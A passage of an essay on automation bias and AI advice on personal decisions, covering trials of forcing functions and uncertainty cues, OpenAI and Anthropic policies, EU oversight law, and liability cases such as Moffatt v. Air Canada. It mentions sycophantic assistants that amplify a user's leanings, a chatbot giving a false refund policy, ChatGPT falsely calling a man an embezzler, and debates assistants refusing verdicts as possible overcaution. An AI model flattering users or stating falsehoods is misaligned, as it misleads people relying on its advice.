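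Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop noticing warnings when they see too many.

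Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a trial that shows both gains and losses for users. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer, with the model's least certain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which people then had to work out from the reasoning.

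The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The last two columns are my calculation of how often people would choose correctly between switching and staying if these rates held.

| What participants saw | Switched when the advice was right | Stayed when the advice was wrong | Right choice if the AI is right in 50% of disagreements | Right choice if it is right in 90% |
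|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Leaving the answer implicit helped people reject bad advice, but they also seemed to use less of the good advice. On these figures, leaving the answer out does more harm than good once the AI is right in more than about 70% of disagreements. The drop in the use of good advice could be due to chance on the logic questions, but it was clear on the bean jars, where 91% of people moved at least slightly towards helpful advice when they saw a number, compared with 67% when they had to do the final calculation themselves. Leaving out the number also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the time they had spent on the question.

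Surprisingly, the disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information", looks best in the table. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the overall improvement was only just statistically significant and did not appear on the bean jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial in *Medical Education* titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

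Everyone in the trial had to answer before seeing any advice, so the trial can't measure how much answering first helps. People who saw plain advice still switched to it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong and differed from their first answer. Shaw and Nave's participants, who did not have to answer first, followed 80% of wrong answers, but many would have chosen the same tempting answer unaided.

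Asking for the user's view first could backfire on personal questions, because an assistant that tends to agree with its users can do so more easily once it knows their opinion. A user who types "I'm leaning towards leaving" may get back a more confident version of the same thought. It would be safer for people to write down their view where the assistant can't read it, much as the Athenians kept their two options hidden from Delphi.

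Friction would also be less annoying if it appeared only when needed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarizes a study of 77 people using a model that the researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly. An assistant could perhaps respond to such signs with a question or a pause, but signs of over-reliance are much less clear in a conversation about a marriage.

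### Doubt, explanations and sources

An assistant can tell people how much to trust an answer. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", and *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that expressing uncertainty in the first person can make people rely less on a model's answers. This reduced reliance is useful if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. If it hedges every answer, people will discount good answers or stop noticing the hedges.

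Bo and colleagues tested a signal of doubt that highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. But a model can be unsure which of two synonyms to use while being right about the fact, or it can fluently state something false. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence, but they became no better at telling good advice from bad.

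People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had chosen well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they made the right choice. An assistant that asked "Are you sure?" would therefore fail to stop many of the people who had chosen wrongly.

Even when a model expresses doubt appropriately, other cues to its reliability affect how far people rely on it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, found that people relied 30% more on models they perceived as more competent and 10% more on answers to questions involving calculation. They argue that developers should measure how far people rely on a model's answers as well as whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

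Explanations can increase overreliance, because a wrong answer with reasons is more convincing than a wrong answer alone. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If an assistant says the notice period is one month and quotes the contract clause, the user can check it in seconds. But checking a three-paragraph explanation of why the user would be happier elsewhere is as hard as answering the question.

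Sources seem to help more. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which sources helped people reject incorrect answers, although both sources and explanations could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. It also cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. An assistant might ask, "Which of these reasons would still matter to you in a year?" A clarifying question about salary or savings, by contrast, gives the assistant more information but leaves the judgment with it.

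A numerical confidence score makes little sense for advice on a personal decision. An assistant might reasonably estimate a 70% chance that a start-up will survive for two years. But "I'm 70% sure you should join it" mixes that forecast with a guess about how much the user would mind losing the job, and the user can't tell whether the doubt is about the start-up or about their own preferences.

### A second opinion from another model

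People could also ask a different model the same question, as some of DeepSeek's fortune-telling users did. This helps most when the models make different mistakes.

| Mistakes the models have in common | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each model's 10, as expected by chance | 82 | 1 (1.2%) |
| 5 of 10 | 90 | 5 (5.6%) |
| All 10 | 100 | 10 (10%) |

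When models share more mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A user who sees only the agreement can't tell how many mistakes the models share.

Models may share mistakes because their makers train them on similar text and reward similar behavior, such as agreeing with the user. With personal questions, the user's own account can be another cause. If I describe a quarrel with my manager and leave out what I said to start it, every model I ask will lack that fact. A friend who was in the room would be a better second opinion than more models, because the friend heard what I said.

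Disagreement between models may be more useful here than agreement. If one model advises leaving and another advises staying, the user may have to look at the reasons or admit to already having a preference. But they can also just take the answer they like, and asking more models makes it easier to find one. I know of no trial that tests whether a second model's opinion changes what people decide. An assistant that argues the other side may not discourage requests for verdicts either. In the three-week trial, people asked the challenging assistant for verdicts as often as they asked the sycophantic one.

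### Showing people their own habits

These measures are meant to change what people ask an assistant rather than how it answers. After Cheng and colleagues gave 52 people reports on how they used AI, 19 said they would ask for fewer verdicts. But participants gave an average rating of only 4.8 out of 7 when asked whether the reports had made them think more carefully about their use of AI. Intentions stated after seeing a surprising chart are also weak evidence that people changed their habits. Researchers could test for a change by giving reports to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves' messages three months later.

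Anthropic also thinks changing the model is unlikely to be enough, because people actively ask for verdicts. It recommends teaching users to recognize when they are handing over a judgment. It adds that its current safeguards mostly work on single exchanges, so they may miss a pattern that builds up over weeks. A safeguard that tracked each user over time might detect someone who asks about every text message, but it would require monitoring their private life more closely.

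### Changed answers and changed behavior

| Measure | What studies have shown it to change |
|---|---|
| Considerations without a verdict | The model's answers |
| Answering first, delay and other forcing measures | Users' choices in some one-off tasks, but not in others |
| Leaving the answer implicit | Users' choices on test questions, with less use of good advice on some of them |
| Stated uncertainty | How much users rely on answers, but not reliably whether they rely on the right ones |
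| Explanations and sources | Users' choices, for better or worse depending on how easily they can check |
| A second model | Nothing yet for personal decisions |
| Reports on users' habits | Users' stated intentions |

The measures known to affect behavior were tested on tasks with right answers, where success means fewer errors. Leaving a decision with the user is a different aim. For example, a person could reject all bad advice about how many beans are in a jar and still want an assistant to choose between two job offers for them.

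### What developers have adopted

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that if a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and weigh pros and cons. OpenAI described the aim as "guiding—not deciding" and promised new behavior soon for high-stakes personal decisions. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

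The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version says the assistant should help people navigate the world autonomously, "rather than overreaching and making decisions for them" (OpenAI, 2025). Its example of a good reply to a question about a break-up begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you".

OpenAI wants the assistant to do more than refuse. In its approved reply to a user who asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice, but says that most people do better with broad index funds and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. OpenAI treats a reply that only explains why the assistant can't advise as a violation.

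The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the models do not yet fully match the Spec, which is usually up to three months ahead of their behavior. Cheng and colleagues' tests in the summer of 2026 suggest a larger gap. About a year after OpenAI's statement on break-ups, its GPT-5.5 gave oracular answers more consistently than any other model family they compared. The tests don't measure the policy's effect directly, because they used OpenAI's programming interface instead of ChatGPT and included requests as small as a plan for the evening.

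*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. According to an article in Lawfare, the document lists "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" among at least fourteen values for Claude to weigh, in no particular order. Respect for autonomy gives Claude a reason to withhold a verdict, but it could equally be a reason to give one to an adult who asks. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document.

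### Is it paternalistic to withhold a verdict?

People often ask for a verdict because they want one, and a good friend would usually give it. An assistant that declines to give one does most harm to people with nobody else to ask, since someone who can afford a career coach can get a recommendation there. A verdict might also help, since even a coin toss seems to have helped some of Levitt's participants.

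It is also odd for a company to protect people's right to decide by overruling their decision to ask for an opinion.

One reply is that few people want only verdicts. When Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 donors how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned towards being told what to do. But they had just seen a report on their own habits. In the test with actual answers, participants who simply picked the answer they preferred slightly favoured verdicts.

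A better reply is that an assistant can start with considerations and still give an opinion if the user asks again. The objection is much weaker against a default than against a ban. OpenAI distinguishes between defaults, which users can change, and hard rules, which they can't. Yet the October 2025 Model Spec puts the sentence about not making decisions for people in a section marked "root", OpenAI's label for hard rules. Read literally, that would prevent the assistant from giving a verdict even if the user insisted. OpenAI says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary, and this one hardly seems necessary for a choice between two flats.

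Some questions also call for a clear answer. If someone asks whether to go back to a partner who has threatened to kill them, a balanced list of pros and cons would be a bad reply. In OpenAI's own examples, the assistant gives direct advice when a person may be in danger. When a user who hasn't slept for two nights asks for flights to Iceland the next day, the assistant in the approved reply urges them to rest and talk to a professional or someone they trust. The assistant has to judge how risky a situation is before it can decide how much to leave to the user.

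An assistant can also give its view and still leave the decision to the user. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that AI point out when a decision is especially important, and ask whether the person should involve others, gather more information or consider more options. For the job question, the assistant might answer directly about notice periods, estimate the chances of finding other work, and suggest talking to the partner who shares the rent. The user could then ask what the assistant would do. These are proposals, and we don't know whether people would find such answers helpful or skip to the last line.

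Withholding a verdict can also benefit the company that makes the assistant. An assistant that lists pros and cons and adds "only you can decide" leaves the user, like Croesus at Delphi, with both the decision and the blame, even if the list omitted the most important fact.

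## Which rules keep a person or company answerable?

When an AI assistant declines to give a verdict, its user keeps the responsibility for the decision. Laws and workplace rules can also hold answerable the official who follows a system, the organization that uses it or the company that built it. A good rule makes it harder for whoever controls a decision to blame somebody or something else, while a bad one moves the blame to a person who had little control.

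Researchers have directly tested one such rule, the duty to explain a decision, with mixed results. Court rulings show that liability can stop a company from denying responsibility for its software. Rules that require record-keeping or protect staff who override a system are supported mostly by argument.

### Having to explain a decision

The first experiments on this came from aviation. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes one that measured the underlying problem. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, and half of them had a computer aid that told them when a gauge or a map position needed a response. The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, though they had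 been told that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. (The aid still helped overall, raising the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89.)

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested a remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). In a flight simulation, participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds.

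In an earlier study, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling experienced professional pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Later tests have not settled the matter. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, all three related to sharing and scores. They did not clearly differ in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, the measure meant to show that expecting an interview had made people feel accountable.

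*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the situation lawmakers have in mind. In the study, 93 people, mostly students, chose job applicants with the help of AI ratings that contained deliberate errors. One group read that European law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These participants reported feeling more responsible than the control group, but they did not clearly check more. In the first task they opened about 10 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group and 15 in a group warned about system errors.

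This doesn't show that accountability is useless, because the margin of error was wide enough to allow for an effect as large as the warning's. The task was also easy. Every group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average, so extra checking could improve the result only a little. Even the people who read the warning chose no better than the control group.

Having money at stake can also make people more careful, though it doesn't require them to explain anything. In one of the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. The share of correct answers was 16% with money at stake and 11% without, which is still poor.

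The effect of a duty to give reasons also depends on when it applies. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only if they rejected the recommendation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a stricter version in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. Staff need a written justification and a supervisor's approval to override the software.

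Rules that require a written reason only for overriding a system's recommendation make following it easier than overriding it. Suppose an official faces one unit of blame for wrongly following or wrongly overriding a recommendation, and finds writing up an override as unpleasant as a fifth of a unit of blame. The official will then follow any recommendation with more than a 40% chance of being right, instead of the 50% that would apply without the write-up. Requiring a reason for either choice removes the difference, provided that "the system recommended it" doesn't count as a reason.

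### Human oversight in European law

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including one for explicit consent. The word "solely" gives an organization a reason to have an employee approve whatever the software produces, because the organization can then say that a person decided, even though the employee adds little scrutiny.

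A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made it harder to shift responsibility. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

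The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left unprotected, because SCHUFA, which produced the score, could say that the bank had decided, while the bank could not explain the score. The ruling stops a company from shifting blame to the person at the end of the process. It leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score for this rule to apply, and a bank might now overrule a few scores to appear less reliant on them.

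The EU AI Act goes further by requiring that human overseers be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, education, policing and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply them in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop the systems. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

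The high-risk rules are not yet binding because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now must "support the development of" that understanding.

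Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question this provision because it makes the developer responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although many of the causes, such as workload and time pressure, lie with the organization that uses the system. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring those organizations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*).

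Learning about automation bias may help a little. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study in which participants who were taught about the bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were not. In the same study, crews of two were as prone to the bias as people working alone. This casts some doubt on another part of Article 14, which requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. But the crews worked together, whereas the Act requires the two people to verify the match separately, as Sennacherib supposedly required of his diviners.

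These laws mostly protect people from decisions that organizations make about them. If someone asks a chatbot whether to resign, the decision is personal, so no employer or agency has to appoint anyone to oversee it.

### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff do, but they rely on the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

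The second part of the argument is that an agency can adopt a bad system more easily if officials and the public believe that a human check makes it safe. When the system causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to check it. Elish calls an employee in this position a "moral crumple zone".

In Green's main example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the technology blamed the way police had used it. The police chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, and said on television, "What failed was a horrible investigation." By the chief's account, the system was wrong 96% of the time.

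The investigators deserved some of that blame, because a system that is usually wrong makes careful checking more important. But they had not chosen the system, and blaming them gave the chief and the companies no reason to stop using it.

Some rules also encourage overseers to disagree with a system just to look independent. Green notes that, under guidance from European regulators, a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the system too often. If a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a reviewer reverses one answer in ten at random, accuracy falls to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

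One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the software's errors. Evidence that people often oversee algorithms badly does not show that they always will, and Green accepts that better training or design might bring some improvement.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Article 14 deals mainly with power and information. An official whose main aim is to avoid blame could have both and still lack fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that effective oversight may need to involve several people, levels of management or organizations. That would answer part of Green's complaint about leaving everything to one employee, but each person involved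 would also have more people to blame.

Green proposes making the agency answer for the system before anyone uses it. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that staff can oversee it, and get approval after a public review. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. However, Green reports no trial of this, and approval by senior people does not guarantee that a system is sound. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt after officials' legal warning had disappeared from the proposal. A public review might have exposed that omission, but only if somebody outside the department had known what to look for.

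### Companies that put a chatbot in front of customers

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

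Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", an argument it called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

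The airline tried to treat its own chatbot as an independent oracle. The ruling puts the cost on the party that could have corrected the chatbot, which gives that party a reason to do so. But the precedent is modest, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and a large airline can easily afford C$650.

The case was also unusually simple because Moffatt had asked about a written policy and kept a screenshot of the answer. If the chatbot had advised Moffatt to skip the funeral, there would have been no policy to check the advice against and probably no financial loss to recover.

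### Companies that build the assistant

If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT the same question, Air Canada would not have been responsible for the answer, and OpenAI could have pointed to its terms of use, under which users should not rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. By accepting the terms, a user agrees in advance to take at least some of the blame.

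Such warnings can help a company in court. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as an embezzler, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and the journalist had not believed the story. OpenAI has also relied on its terms in a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. In November 2025 it argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to his death and that he had broken its rules.

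The Raines claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. If courts accept claims like these, a company will find it harder to escape liability by telling users to rely on its assistant at their own risk. That would give developers a stronger reason to fix dangerous behavior, which users can't fix themselves.

Liability could give developers another reason to have their assistants withhold verdicts, since a developer is harder to sue if its assistant only lists considerations than if it gives an opinion. But the Raine case concerns a death, and somebody who resigned on ChatGPT's advice and regretted it would probably have no claim. For most personal decisions, then, the threat of a lawsuit changes little.

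### Records of the question and the reason

Without records, an investigator has to rely on the account of the person who may be at fault. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organizations to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. Six months could be far too short for a scandal that takes years to investigate. Robodebt, for example, began in 2015, and the royal commission reported in 2023.

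An investigator also needs more than a system's log, which may show that an officer approved a recommendation after 40 seconds, but not why. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organizational chart does not prove oversight. It lists better evidence, including a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, and what would trigger an intervention.

To discourage blame shifting, a record should include the exact question put to an AI, every answer, and the reason for acting on one of them. The final answer alone may look like independent support for a decision, but the full history would show whether someone kept asking until they got it. The Athenians took a similar precaution when they sealed their two options in jars so that nobody could later change what they had asked Apollo.

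The same rule could lead some people to hide their consultations. The intern who used ChatGPT on a judge's draft had no permission to do so, and an employee who knows that the office system records everything may use a private phone instead. Written reasons can also become a formality, as when a busy judge in Kentucky could write "flight risk" out of routine. I know of no trial that tests whether keeping such records makes people follow fewer bad recommendations. The accountability experiments offer only indirect support, because their participants expected somebody to question them, and a log that nobody reads would not create that expectation.

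### Protecting people who override

Article 14 will require that an overseer be able to override a high-risk system, but it does not cover what happens to an overseer who does so and is wrong. If that person loses their job while a colleague who followed a bad recommendation keeps theirs, the power to override will be of little use.

Under American aviation law, a pilot in an emergency that needs immediate action may break the flight rules as far as necessary, but must send the regulator a written report if it asks for one. An employer could adopt the same approach to AI recommendations by promising not to punish employees for overriding one if they checked the relevant facts and recorded an honest reason at the time.

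Complete immunity for overriding a system would go too far. If staff could be blamed only for wrongly following it, their safest course would be to override every recommendation they were not certain of. The protection therefore has to cover careful people who follow a bad recommendation too, and it has to allow a pattern of bad decisions to be corrected. Green cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations for release to detain people, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A rule that protected every sincere override would protect those decisions too.

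Two findings suggest that protecting people who override an AI could work. Kentucky's judges became more lenient once the law gave them a recommendation to point to, and mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had looked at the scan twice before wrongly overruling an AI. But the Kentucky law protected judges who followed a recommendation, and the jurors were judging a fictional doctor. Neither study tested a promise to protect people who override.

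*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* proposes a different way to reduce the pressure, by having the system withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. The official then has no recommendation to contradict in the cases where one would have been least useful. This proposal comes from a mathematical model, and an official could still take a missing recommendation as a sign of trouble.

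An employer could test protection for staff who override the AI by introducing it in some randomly chosen offices before others. The employer would have to check how often the overrides were right, not just count them, because staff could override more often by ignoring good advice. It would also have to check whether staff had become more willing to say that a decision was their own.
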